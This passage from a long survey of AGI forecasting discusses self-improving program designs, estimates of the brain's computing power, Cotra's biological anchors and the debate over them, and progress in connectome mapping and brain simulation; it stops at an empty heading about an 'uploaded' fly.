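Even when a proof exists, the search may take too long to find it. Schmidhuber shows that his starting search is as fast as any other method, apart from a constant factor. That factor does not depend on how hard the proof is, but it can be enormous.

The search gives each proof-writing program a share of its time, and longer programs get much smaller shares. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 10⁻²⁰. Suppose it needs only 1,000 steps to write the required proof. The search will then take something like

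$$\frac{1{,}000}{10^{-20}} = 10^{23}$$

steps to get there. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would need about three million years.

Schmidhuber answers that a Gödel machine can improve its own search. Earlier methods, such as Marcus Hutter's, have a fixed search, so they can never reduce the constant factors in their running time, which Schmidhuber puts at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine can reduce its constant as soon as it proves that a change to the search is worthwhile. It can also reuse the programs that wrote its earlier proofs. But it has to find the first proof with its original, slow search. Programmers can help by starting the machine with better methods of proof, but its early progress then depends on how much they already know about proving such things.

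Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on implementing the Gödel machine in the early 2010s, but it remains mainly a theoretical design. Nobody has reported one that used proofs to improve itself substantially on a practical problem.

### Goertzel's OpenCog and Hyperon

In 2008, without waiting for proofs, Goertzel and his colleagues started OpenCog, an open-source project that grew out of Novamente. Its programs share a memory, which is a large network of facts, goals and procedures. One program computes inferences using probabilities, another evolves new procedures by trial and error, and another selects which parts of the memory get attention.

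Each of these methods, used alone, soon runs into more possibilities than it can examine. Goertzel proposes that when one gets stuck, the others can help, which he calls cognitive synergy. Suppose a household robot has to open a jammed drawer. The reasoning program may have thousands of relevant facts and no way to tell which to try first. The attention program can direct it to the few that proved useful with other drawers. If that fails, the evolutionary program can test variations of a procedure for opening doors and save the best one in the shared memory, so the reasoning program can use it in its next plan. This works only if each method can use what the others store, and badly matched methods could just as easily hinder one another.

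Goertzel and his colleagues later redesigned the system from scratch. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) they argue that it has enough breadth and complexity to reach human-level AGI and go beyond it. They doubt that any simple architecture can do this, including one built around a large language model. Hyperon has its own programming language, MeTTa, and stores programs in the same network as everything else, so a program can inspect and rewrite another program, or itself, without needing a proof first. They expect the system to reach human level partly by learning on its own and partly through human teaching and supervision, so their plan depends less on an intelligence explosion than Good's or Yudkowsky's does.

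By 2025 the project had built mostly tools. Goertzel's group had used earlier versions to control virtual dogs that learned tricks, such as fetching, from examples. The developers released a first test version of Hyperon in 2024, and in 2025 they were still working on faster versions of its memory and language. There is little published evidence that combining the methods helps on large, difficult problems, or that Hyperon can make itself substantially more capable.

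### Running out of easy gains

A self-improving program might succeed in proving or testing its rewrites and still slow down, because it makes the easy improvements first. According to a post on Princeton CITP's blog, designing machines may be like playing chess, where each further gain in skill takes much more computing power than the last. If a program's speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, its progress will be barely faster than linear. Each gain would come slightly sooner than the one before, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

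The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar case from the history of computing. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about a 33-million-fold increase. Thorstad thinks computers clearly did not become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in hardware had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling.

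*Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the same paper, applies this to Bostrom's version of the hidden premise. Bostrom assumes that "recalcitrance", his word for how hard a system is to improve, falls rapidly as the system gets better. Thorstad replies that diminishing returns from hardware suggest recalcitrance has been rising.

How serious this is depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means a player's expected score is ten times the opponent's, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. Thorstad's figures are also about adding hardware to programs that people designed. They are weaker evidence about a program that can redesign its own methods, although that program might also use up the best ideas first.

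Yudkowsky's main counterevidence is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though one might expect it to if each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. He calls this argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also shows only what natural selection could do with brains, and engineers may face quite different obstacles.

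*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* suggests that a program could make up for diminishing returns by improving at about 30 levels, from its hardware to its basic algorithm. Returns would shrink at each level, but the gains from different levels could multiply. If each level yielded a 10% gain before running out, the total improvement would be about 17 times. If each yielded a doubling, it would be about a billion times. The argument shows that small gains can combine into a large one, but the result depends almost entirely on the gain per level, which nobody knows, and on whether an improvement at one level leaves the others unaffected.

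An intelligence explosion does not have to go on forever. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use the term for a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, and such a chain could end there. For a forecast of AGI to be right, the program only has to reach human level before its gains run out. Diminishing returns are therefore a stronger objection to Good's conclusion than to the prediction of a human-level machine. They undermine that prediction only if the program starts so far below human level that it uses up the easy gains before getting there.

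### From a mechanism to a date

Good gave dates, but he did not derive them from his argument. In 1962 he offered 1978 as his "guess" for when this would happen. He supported his cost estimate with a count of the brain's neurons, but he gave no such reasoning for the year. By 1965 he was more cautious, calling it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

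Schmidhuber derives his date from the timing of historical events, not from the Gödel machine or any other self-improving program. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he lists what he considers the most important events of the past 40,000 years and finds that the intervals between them shrink exponentially, with each event about half as far from a point near 2040 as the one before it. The result depends on which events he chose, and he himself asks whether the pattern merely reflects how people allocate memory to the past.

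Goertzel based his dates on how much work he thought remained and how many people would do it. In a 2006 talk he said a positive singularity could be ten years away "if we really, really try". Such a date depends on that effort and moves back each year the effort falls short. It also depends on his confidence in the design, because nobody can estimate the remaining work without knowing whether the finished system would be intelligent.

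Yudkowsky gave no date in either work. In 2002 he wrote that "we have no idea" where open-ended self-improvement begins, or how fast progress would be after that. In 2013 he proposed a research programme to compare theories of the intelligence explosion with historical evidence, and listed its timing among the questions that researchers probably could not answer.

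## Whether computing power equal to a brain is enough

Nobody can predict when an insight will come, so many forecasters based their dates for AGI on the speed of computers, which they could measure. They estimated how much computing the brain does, extended the trend in computer prices and looked for the year when an affordable machine would match the brain. Kurzweil's date of 2029 came partly from a calculation of this kind.

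### Moravec and the retina

Moravec got his figure for the brain's computing power from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did some of the same work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, treated the retina as a device that detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

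$$100 \times 10^{6} \times 10 = 10^{9}$$

instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴. He expected computers this fast to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s and to be in homes before 2030. Supercomputers would get there some 20 years sooner, but he thought nobody would tie up a machine worth $20 million to imitate one person.

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain depends on his choice to scale up from the retina by size. He gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would have given 10¹² instructions per second, a hundredth of his figure.

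Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the match only weakly supports his estimate. If Kasparov could apply only a three-hundredth, the same match would imply a brain ten times as powerful.

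Moravec also argued that slow hardware had held back AI software. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers were short of money and kept using machines that did about a million instructions per second. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and programs that read print and recognised speech soon began to work well. The later success of neural networks fits this account, but it shows only that slow computers were an obstacle, not that they were the only one.

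Moravec's hardware forecast has held up. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, notes that a $10,000 graphics processor could already perform up to 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second. That is roughly the speed Moravec forecast, at ten times the price. But no available program could make the processor as capable as a person.

### Why estimates of the brain differ so much

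Joseph Carlsmith made his estimate for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts. He looked for a speed, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second, that would be enough to do everything the brain can do, by any method. Sandberg and Bostrom had instead asked how much computing a copy of the brain would need. Carlsmith compared his approach to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find how many would be enough for a new one, though a better design might use far fewer.

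The method he trusted most starts by counting the signals that neurons send. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thought an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Computing when each neuron fires adds a similar amount.

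| Method | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, using Moravec's figure | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, using neural networks that predict its output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex, compared with programs that classify images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication between neurons, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy the brain uses, compared with a physical limit | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |

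Much of the spread comes from multiplying several uncertain numbers. In the first row, the number of synapses and the firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of 10, and the computation needed per signal by a factor of 100, for a combined factor of 10,000. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, that range alone corresponds to 20 years of growth.

The two retina estimates differ because people disagree about what the retina does. It detects edges, but it also anticipates movement and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict its output more fully need at least 10,000 times as much computing as Moravec estimated. Some of that computing may be unnecessary, since nobody has looked for the network that needs the least. Researchers can scale up from the retina to the whole brain by weight, number of neurons, number of synapses or energy use,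 and the choice changes the result by up to a factor of a thousand.

The estimate in the visual-cortex row relies on even more guesswork. A program that classifies ten images a second uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. In the middle version of the estimate, Carlsmith assumes that the visual cortex spends 1% of its capacity on this task, and that a program as good as a person would need 100 times as much computing. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ for the whole brain, but he calls both assumptions "very made-up". The brain might also exceed the energy limit, because that limit applies to the way present computers do arithmetic, and the brain may compute differently.

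Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ was under 10%. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. If 10¹⁵ is enough, a computer fast enough to run a human-level program existed by that year, but no one had written the program.

### Cotra's biological anchors

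Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work to estimate how much computation training such a program would take. Training can produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so a forecast based on the computation needed for training accounts for part of the software problem that Moravec's hardware forecast left out.

Cotra's 2020 draft report concerns "transformative AI", which she defined as a model that, once many copies were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition is based on effects rather than ability, but she had in mind a machine that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, so her dates are comparable with forecasts of AGI.

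She first used the brain to set the size of the model. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that she assumed a model ten times as large as a human brain, in case artificial networks were less efficient. On Carlsmith's central figure, that means about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text.

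Next she needed the amount of training. This depends on the *horizon length*, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A second may be enough for guessing the next word of a text, while a research project might take months. The total is then

$$\text{training FLOP} = \text{FLOP per subjective second} \times \text{horizon length} \times \text{number of examples}$$

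Her central figure for medium horizons was 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. A model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would reach that total after 10¹⁴ examples of about eight hours each.

Cotra did not know which comparison with biology was right, so she used six "biological anchors" and gave each a weight. The figures in the table come from *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's explanation of her report, except for those in the last column, which belong to a simplified example.

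| Anchor | Training FLOP | Weight | Affordable in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2028 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% | 2038 |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 2040 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2046 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2057 |
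| All the computation done by nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2073 |
| None of these is enough | | 10% | |

In the example, a laboratory has $1 billion to spend in 2025, and this buys training worth 10²⁷ FLOP at 2020 levels of efficiency. Cotra assumed that spending would double every two years, that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. With 2.5 years for algorithms, the three trends give

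$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2.5} + \tfrac{1}{2.5} = 1.3$$

doublings a year. She also capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP. The example's laboratory reaches about $250 billion, close to that cap, in 2041, and after that only the other two trends continue, at 0.8 doublings a year.

The medium-horizon anchor requires 30 million times the computation of 2025, or about 25 doublings. Almost 21 happen by 2041 and the other four take until 2046. The weights, added up from the earliest date, also pass 50% in that row. Cotra spread each anchor over many orders of magnitude and let the trends level off, which made her dates somewhat later. Epoch AI reports her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

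Cotra's 2020 model gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Two years later, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she raised the chance by 2036 to 35% and moved the median to 2040. Her main reason was that a model able to automate most AI research would speed up everything else, so it would count as transformative even if it could not yet do other jobs. Such a model could also learn from shorter tasks. Some of the ten-year shift therefore came from a lower threshold for transformative AI rather than from faster progress towards the original threshold.

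### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021) thought the whole approach was mistaken. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* presented his case as an imaginary conversation with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. It began with Moravec's 1988 book, which had estimated the brain's speed at 10¹³ operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, bringing human-level AI. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

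In symbols, let *C(t)* be the computing power available in year *t*, *K(t)* what people know about building minds, and *N(K)* the computing power they need at that level of knowledge. AGI becomes possible when

$$C(t) \geq N(K(t))$$

Forecasters have a good graph of *C*, but progress in *K* is much harder to measure, and according to Yudkowsky almost nothing is known about *N*. Forecasters need to know all three to calculate a date.

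Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computing power is a poor guide to how much a human-level machine would need, because brains and computers use computation too differently. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so whatever a brain does in half a second it must do in about 100 successive steps, with billions of neurons working in parallel. A chip performs billions of steps one after another. It can imitate 1,000 parallel steps by doing them in turn, but a slow parallel machine cannot in general imitate 1,000 successive ones. Some tasks that take an enormous number of operations in a brain could therefore need little computing on a chip. Yudkowsky was confident that someone who really understood intelligence could build a human-level mind with less computing power than the brain uses.

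He made a similar complaint about Cotra's model. He thought training a giant network with 2020 methods might work by the 2050s, but he expected researchers to find a better method before then. He therefore expected AGI sooner than she did, though he said he did not base this expectation on any biological estimate.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread what the anchors were for. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defended them as limits on when transformative AI is likely to arrive. If training a network at the cost Cotra calculated would produce transformative AI, the year when somebody can afford that training is roughly the latest arrival date, even if engineers find a cheaper way.

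This reply works only if such training would succeed. Karnofsky admitted that it might be prohibitively difficult to give a model enough attempts at a task like scientific research, however much computing a laboratory could buy. A latest date is also not much use as a forecast if the real date could be anywhere before it. Cotra published a probability for each year and a median, not just a latest date.

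### What happened after 2020

Scott Alexander, a blogger who had reviewed the dispute in 2022, looked back on it in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He judged that Cotra had been right on the points her critics found strangest, that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs and that no new method would make her units meaningless. But her median date looked to him about 20 years too late.

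The forecast's main error was its estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra relied mostly on one study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative task because she expected it to be harder to optimise for. She said she had researched this part of the model least. According to figures Alexander cites, algorithms for leading models became about three times as efficient each year, compared with the 1.3 times she expected. Together with faster growth in computing, this made effective training computation grow 10.7-fold a year, rather than the forecast 3.6-fold.

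In the simplified example, if the efficiency of algorithms triples every year from 2025 and everything else stays the same, the medium-horizon date moves from 2046 to 2035. In 2025, John Crox made a fuller correction to Davidson's extended version of the model, which moved its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander finds this encouraging for forecasters, since correcting two inputs was enough to produce a date that now looks reasonable. But 2030 looks reasonable only because many people currently expect AGI around then, and some of them got that expectation from the same trends, so their agreement doesn't test the model. Yudkowsky was wrong to suggest that the trends would soon stop being informative, but he was right that a forecaster could follow the hardware closely and still miss by decades because they didn't know *K*.

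Actual training runs show how loose the connection with the brain is. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a person's brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP of "training" in its first 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Cotra raised this to 10²⁸, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Google's PaLM passed the unadjusted figure in 2022 with about 2.5 × 10²⁴, according to Epoch AI. Public estimates for later models are about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Training Grok 4 therefore took about 500 times the computation a brain does in 32 years, but only a sixty-millionth of Cotra's medium-horizon figure. Adjusting for five years in which algorithms tripled in efficiency annually raises that fraction to about a 250,000th.

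Running a trained model, however, takes much less computation than a brain uses. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra puts a child's brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a leading model at perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, a token being a word or part of one. A person reads about five tokens a second, so the model uses roughly 2 × 10¹² FLOP to process what a person reads in a second, a 500th of what the brain uses in that time. This supports Yudkowsky's point that the two use computation differently, since today's systems take a lot of computation to train and little to run compared with a person.

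Cotra made a comparison more favourable to AI, using a video game. Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic, finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play, which she thought was close to the time a typical ten-year-old would take. In that time the child's brain would do nearly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, enough for the model to process about 450 million tokens. She concluded that the model was significantly more efficient than the child at learning the game. The comparison leaves out earlier learning. A ten-year-old's brain has done about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in its lifetime, far less than is used to train a leading model, and Fable's training data probably included guides to the game.

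The leading systems are neural networks that learned first from very large amounts of text and other data, then from practice on tasks with rewards. Nobody copied them from a brain, and none began as a small program that rewrote itself. Forecasters have also moved away from basing their estimates on the brain. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts, now uses the length of the tasks that existing models can complete to estimate how much computation it takes to automate programming.

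### Whether larger language models will be enough

People who accept that computing power matters now disagree mainly about language models. Yann LeCun, who helped develop the convolutional network and left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence at any size. He thinks a system that learns mostly by predicting text does not acquire an adequate model of the physical world, so it cannot predict the results of its actions and use those predictions to plan. He wants networks that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the outline of what will happen next, rather than every detail.

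He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received some 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person well over 100,000 years to read. He infers that text is a poor substitute for experience. One objection is that children born blind grow up just as intelligent with far less data, so the number of bytes cannot be what matters most.

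He has also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

$$P = (1 - e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer would be right 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. The formula assumes that a model never notices a mistake and corrects it. Later models often do, and Alexander points out that by 2026 they could complete tasks that take people hours, which would be practically impossible if the formula held.

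LeCun's broader claim about planning is harder to dismiss. In August 2026 Cotra scored her January predictions and found that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead. But no AI agent had come close to organising an ordinary wedding for 100 guests. She expected weaknesses in reliability and judgement to matter a great deal in a real project of that size. Planned Obsolescence also warns that easily specified milestones like hers tend to be easier for AI.

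People who expect more computation and training to be enough usually reply that critics have not said in advance what language models will be unable to do. Karnofsky doubted that there is any stable difference between "true understanding" and very good pattern recognition, since people's own reasoning often fails in unfamiliar situations. He added that the need for a breakthrough would make a forecast too early only if researchers could not achieve it in time, even with far more money and talent than the field used to have.

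Forecasters disagree about what to scale. In 2022, a reader commenting on Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* worried that only about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text were available, when her model required 22 trillion. That estimate was too low, because Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. More text may still bring smaller gains than it used to. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) takes GPT-5 as some evidence that OpenAI was gaining less from larger initial training runs than from reinforcement learning.

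LeCun's alternative would also be a large neural network that needs a great deal of data and computing. Its success would contradict the hope placed in language models, but not Moravec's belief that machines have to wait for hardware. For forecasts of the 2030s, it matters more when growth in computing slows. Redwood Research expected growth in training computation to start slowing around 2029, because spending cannot keep multiplying for long. If larger language models have not reached human level by then, computation will grow by a smaller percentage each year, and forecasts for the later 2030s will depend more on new ideas.

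## How far brain mapping and simulation have come

Researchers could study the brain for new ideas, or they could copy a brain, which would require fewer new ideas. Both routes depend on how quickly neuroscientists can map brains and turn the maps into working models. Henry Markram made the best-known prediction about this in July 2009, when he told a TED conference in Oxford that he would simulate the human brain in a computer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, according to *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019).

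### Markram's ten-year promise

Markram was then four years into the Blue Brain Project. The NESS (2009), a sceptics' society, reported that week that his team had modelled about 10,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, and that each one needed the processing power of a laptop. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

In January 2013 the European Commission chose his larger plan, the Human Brain Project, for one of two very large research grants. *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (Theil, 2015) puts the award at $1.3 billion, but the project had cost about €600 million by its end in September 2023. The EU paid roughly two-thirds of that.

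Early in the Human Brain Project, in July 2014, more than 800 people signed an open letter criticising its science and organisation. Theil reported that critics blamed the project's troubles on poor management and unreasonably ambitious goals. A mediation committee largely sided with the critics in 2015, and Markram lost control of the project. His successors concentrated on shared tools for neuroscientists, including a detailed atlas of the human brain. They did not simulate a whole human brain in anything like the detail he had promised.

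Blue Brain continued separately until the end of 2024. Its largest published model, from that year, has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, and represents a region of rat cortex that handles touch. The team built it without a map of the real connections, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They placed neurons of 60 shapes in the proportions that anatomists had counted, let two neurons connect wherever their branches came close enough, and then deleted connections until the totals matched measurements. The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of living tissue, and it responded to simulated whisker movements with realistic timing.

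The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the connections in such a model are realistic only statistically. The model is like a street plan that has the right number of streets of each length but doesn't match any actual city. Matching recorded activity doesn't show that the model is accurate either, because many different settings of a detailed model can produce the same overall activity.

The number of neurons in Blue Brain's models grew 420-fold in 15 years. At that rate, the project would have reached the human brain's 86 billion neurons in about 2049, but the connections between them would still have been guesses.

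### How a connectome is made

To replace the guesses, researchers have to trace the connections in real tissue, using the slicing and electron microscopy that the 2008 roadmap proposed. The slices are a few tens of nanometres thick. The software that follows neurons from one slice to the next can mistakenly break one neuron into pieces or join two into one. A single false join can give a neuron thousands of connections that belong to its neighbour, so human proofreaders check and correct the traced shapes.

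John White and colleagues published the first connectome, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, in 1986. It took 15 years because they had to do nearly all the tracing by hand. Their computer's 64 kilobytes of memory were not enough, so they followed the neurons across printed photographs with coloured pens. They also had to combine images from five worms.

In 2024 a large consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons first, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting the results. That is roughly half an hour per neuron, compared with 11 hours when another team traced fly neurons by hand in 2018.

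The largest map of mammalian brain tissue so far, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. It contains 120,000 neurons, about as many as the fly's brain, and 523 million synapses, ten times as many as the fly's. Before cutting up the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, so they could compare what neurons did with how they were connected. Proofreading is far from finished. By January 2025, people had corrected the tracing of outgoing fibres for only about 1,700 neurons.

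| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Images at 10-nanometre resolution | Largest piece mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | 4–12 terabytes | Whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | 80 terabytes | Whole brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 450 mm³ | 1 million terabytes | 1 mm³ |
| Human | 86 billion | About 1.2 million mm³ | 2–3 billion terabytes | 1 mm³ |

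A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. But the amount of imaging depends on volume, and a mouse's brain is about 11,000 times as large as a fly's, while a person's is about 2,700 times as large as a mouse's. In the human sample, taken during a patient's epilepsy surgery, proofreaders had finished only 104 of about 16,000 cells when the team published it in 2024.

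### What a wiring map leaves out

Electron microscopes show little of what each synapse does, and they often miss gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neurons. Neurons also release neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can affect cells the releasing neuron has no synapse with. These effects can last from seconds to hours.

In a 2023 experiment, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in a worm's head one at a time and watched which others responded. Across the 23,433 pairs they measured, signals often travelled differently from what the wiring diagram predicted, partly because neurons release chemicals outside the synapses.

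A map also records only a single moment. An emulation that could learn a new job would need rules for how each synapse changes with experience, and most large models keep their synapses fixed. Nobody can yet tell from a brain map what an animal has learned. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, is helping to run a contest with a $100,000 grand prize, not yet won, for the first person to decode a non-trivial memory from a static brain map.

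### The roundworm, forty years on

Nobody has yet emulated the roundworm *C. elegans*, even though its wiring has been mapped and an ordinary computer can run a model of its 302 neurons. Emulating a nervous system therefore takes more than a wiring map and a fast computer.

OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its developers had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage, so they used values from other animals. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the nervous system drives the body but receives no sensory signals.

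A Chinese team closed that loop in 2024 with BAAIWorm, a simulated worm that zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. It models 136 of the worm's neurons and a body with 96 muscles. The team checked five of the modelled neurons against electrical recordings and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of living worms. Unlike a real worm, BAAIWorm doesn't sleep, look for mates or learn which smells lead to food. No worm simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides.

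Researchers mainly lack data on what the worm's neurons do. The best recordings cover about half of them, for minutes at a time and at fewer than two images a second. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict their brain activity about 20 seconds ahead at most. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting two minutes ahead by this method would require recordings from more than 8,000 worms.

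Critics of emulation often bring up the worm, and Schons replies in *Building Brains on a Computer* that it is harder to record than some larger animals, because it bends into loops as it crawls and no current algorithm can follow its neurons through every shape. The defence is fair, since few people have worked on the problem and the worm may depend unusually heavily on chemistry. Most of its neurons send graded signals instead of the all-or-nothing pulses common in larger brains. But the defence also implies that a connectome alone is not enough, and the shortage of recordings is worse in mammals.

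### Large simulations and accurate ones

The fruit fly gives more encouraging evidence. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned its connectome into a simulation of more than 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires if the total crosses a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j* is

$$w_{ij} = W \, s_i \, n_{ij}$$

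where *n* is the number of synapses in the connectome, *s* is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, and *W* is the strength of one synapse, which is the same everywhere. A neuron with 20 excitatory synapses onto another therefore has a connection of 20*W*.

Shiu's team had to fit only one number, *W*. They chose it so that activating the fly's sugar sensors would make a motor neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. When they checked 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming against experiments on real flies, 91% were correct. So in some circuits, the wiring contains much of what a modeller needs to know. However, these circuits run fairly directly from a sense organ to a muscle, and the model's neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active.

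Other teams have simulated far more neurons with much poorer information about how they connect.

| Simulation | Neurons | Where the wiring came from | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, 2024 | 136 | Electron microscopy, with fitted synapses | Zigzag movement towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly brain, 2024 | 127,000 | Electron microscopy | Responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
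| Rat cortex (Blue Brain), 2024 | 4.2 million | Closeness of model neurons | Spontaneous activity and responses to whisker movement |
| Mouse cortex (Fugaku), 2025 | Nearly 10 million | Databases of cell types and regional connections | Activity at rest |
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | Cell densities and typical connection patterns | Neuron activity in an eye-movement reflex |
| Human brain (Fudan), 2024 | 86 billion | Brain scans of one person | Average activity seen in scans |

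A Japanese group and the Allen Institute, a brain-research centre in Seattle, built the mouse simulation. It has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). The researchers divided each neuron into several interacting compartments, which is more detail than Shiu's fly simulation includes. The supercomputer Fugaku took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity (Liarokapis, 2025, *Simulation of How Brain Works*).

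Nobody has mapped the individual synapses of a whole mouse cortex, so the team had to construct the wiring. They used the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections, according to GeekWire, which quotes Anton Arkhipov, one of the team's leaders, calling the result "a technical milestone". That description is reasonable because the simulation shows that a computer can handle a cortex of this size. But the simulated cortex is at rest and has no body, so there is little opportunity to test whether it works like a mouse's.

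The human simulation from Fudan University is larger still and much less accurate. Schons explains that its builders inferred the wiring from a scan of one author's brain, at a resolution far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. On 14,000 graphics processors, the model ran up to 120 times slower than real time, for about five minutes of simulated time. Its activity correlated well with brain scans taken while a person looked at pictures, but the team had tuned the model to match those scans.

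Computing power is no longer the main obstacle for models with simple neurons. Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain would take about 20 graphics processors and a human brain about 20,000, the capacity of a large data centre. Moving data between processors would still slow the simulation. In Sandberg's 2014 model, hardware was the last requirement to be met in more than half of the runs, but he assumed that emulation would probably need more detailed neurons, which take about 10,000 times as much computing by the 2008 roadmap's figures. If he was right, hardware could still cause a long delay.

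### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

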